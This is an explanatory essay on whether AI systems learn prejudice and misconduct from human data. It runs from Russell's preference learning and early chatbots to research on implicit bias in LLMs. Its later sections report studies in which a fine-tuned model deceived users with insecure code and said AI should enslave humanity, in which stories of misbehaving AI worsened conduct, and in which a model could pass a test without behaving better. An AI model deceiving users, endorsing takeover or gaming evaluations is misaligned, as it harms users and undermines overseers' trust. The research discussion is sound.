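In his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell used the example of someone who takes things from the fridge that they shouldn't. The robot doesn't have to copy this behavior. It can try to understand why the person does it, and perhaps help them resist.

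Russell also rejects the idea that developers should give machines a set of human values. He calls this "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid" in a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. He argues that a machine should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and treat its predictions as uncertain.

If this can work, then Bryson was wrong to tell Princeton Alumni Weekly that AI can't be better than human intelligence, at least in conduct. A machine could hold information about all our prejudices without acting on any of them. Caliskan and colleagues also hoped to achieve this by separating perception from action.

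*Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a post on an online forum, objects that a machine which learns our preferences from our behavior will learn lying, stealing and cheating. Russell's example of the fridge answers part of this objection, because knowing that people steal is not the same as wanting to steal. But some preferences are themselves prejudiced. If a landlord doesn't want Black tenants, a machine that served only the landlord would act on that preference.

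Russell's machine would have to consider the tenants' preferences as well. In reply to Gardels, he discussed the more extreme case of a religious belief that requires killing someone, and said that most of us would give the victim's right to life priority every time. This seems right, but someone must then decide how much each preference counts, and Bryson's question about who chooses applies again.

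Russell's argument also assumes that the machine uses its predictions about people to serve a separate purpose. The early systems weren't built that way. Luda found a reply that a young woman might have sent and then sent it. The program at St George's worked out how the panel would have graded an applicant and gave that grade. A program built only to imitate people will display any of their prejudices it learns about, unless someone adds a filter. The same is true of a large language model after the main stage of its training, when it has learned only to continue a text as its writers might have.

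### From associations to conduct

A system's disposition appears in many different situations, including some that were absent from its training. To have a goal, the system must also choose its actions because they lead to a particular outcome, and try something else if the first attempt fails.

None of the early systems clearly had either in this broad sense. An embedding does nothing by itself. Amazon's models consistently marked down the word "women's", but only when scoring résumés. Tay called feminism a cancer and then said it loved feminism, so it is unlikely to have been campaigning against it. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes Tay as able to recognise and associate patterns but lacking "an epistemology", which presumably means it had no way to judge whether what it said was true.

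The early cases therefore can't show whether learning people's associations leads a system to behave badly in general. Large language models allow a better test, because they answer questions, give advice and make decisions in many situations.

#### Associations behind a polite answer

In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (*PNAS*, 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid prejudiced answers. In a test modelled on the IAT, they gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work, and asked it to write one of the names next to each word. In another test, the model had to make a decision about two people, such as which role each should get.

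The models did well on standard tests that ask about prejudice directly, but they tended to pair names and words in stereotyped ways and to make stereotyped decisions. This bias was widespread across the 21 stereotypes examined, which covered race, gender, religion and health.

Training had changed the models' statements about prejudice more than how they sorted people, much as a child may learn to say that girls can be engineers but still give the toy crane to a boy. This casts doubt on the hope that developers can control the models' conduct without changing the associations.

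However, both tests require the model to choose and give it little information besides the names. A person asked to divide "salary" and "wedding" between Ben and Julia might also assume that the experimenter wanted the stereotype. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave newer models full applications to compare, they found no detectable racial preference in hiring. Associations may matter most when a model has no other information, as they did for the image program that answered "woman" when the cook was hard to make out. Even then, a tendency to choose Ben for the office is very different from a goal of excluding women from it.

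#### Misconduct that spreads

Betley, Tan and colleagues found something much closer to a disposition in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code with a security flaw without telling the user. None of the examples were about politics, violence or the future of AI.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave seriously bad answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the same questions.

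In a second version of the training data, the users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was equally insecure, but the model trained on these examples did not start giving bad answers to other questions. So the flawed code alone can't explain the change in the first model. That model seems to have learned that it was the kind of assistant that deceives its users, and to have behaved that way elsewhere.

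This shows that a narrow set of examples can change a model's general behavior, which none of the early cases showed. It gives less support to the inheritance claim, because the researchers chose the harmful examples on purpose. The data-selection claim fits better, since leaving those examples out would have prevented the change. But the idea of enslaving humanity must have come from elsewhere, most likely the ordinary text in the model's earlier training. As with Grok, general text seems to have supplied the material, and a much smaller influence brought it out.

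#### Learning from stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general text can also influence how a model behaves. Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive or attack their makers. A model trained on this text might learn to predict that AI systems behave badly, and then behave that way itself.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text discussed AI behaving badly or well. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse on tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training to be a helpful assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them.

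Of these studies, this one comes closest to supporting the inheritance claim for conduct. Oddly, though, the models did not inherit a flaw that the writers had, since most people who write about treacherous machines are not treacherous and are often trying to warn others. Harald Korneliussen had expected something similar of word embeddings, remarking that a rant against an association would probably strengthen it.

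The result also supports the data-selection claim, because the models behaved differently when the text was changed. But the remedy that worked was adding good examples, which a company that only deleted offensive passages would have missed. The models were also small compared with commercial ones, where the size of the effect may be different.

#### Teaching the reasons

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried something similar to the upbringing that Caliskan and colleagues had recommended ten years earlier. They trained an older version of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced dilemmas itself in fictional scenarios. It almost completely stopped misbehaving on this test, even though it had practised only on other people's problems.

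Documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how it wants the model to act and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well. But when the researchers trained a model directly on situations like those in the test, its test score improved and its behavior in separate audits did not.

Good conduct can therefore spread to new situations, much as bad conduct did in the experiment with insecure code. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a model must behave like the worst of its training data. But a model can also pass a test because it has learned to handle that kind of test, without behaving any better elsewhere.

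The comparison with children is more apt than the solution Bryson drew from it, which was to control what a program says with explicit rules. Kutasov and colleagues instead changed the learned system itself, and it then behaved better in situations for which nobody had written a rule. The drawback is that people can see what a rule does by reading it, but can check the effects of this training only by observing the model in many situations it wasn't trained on.
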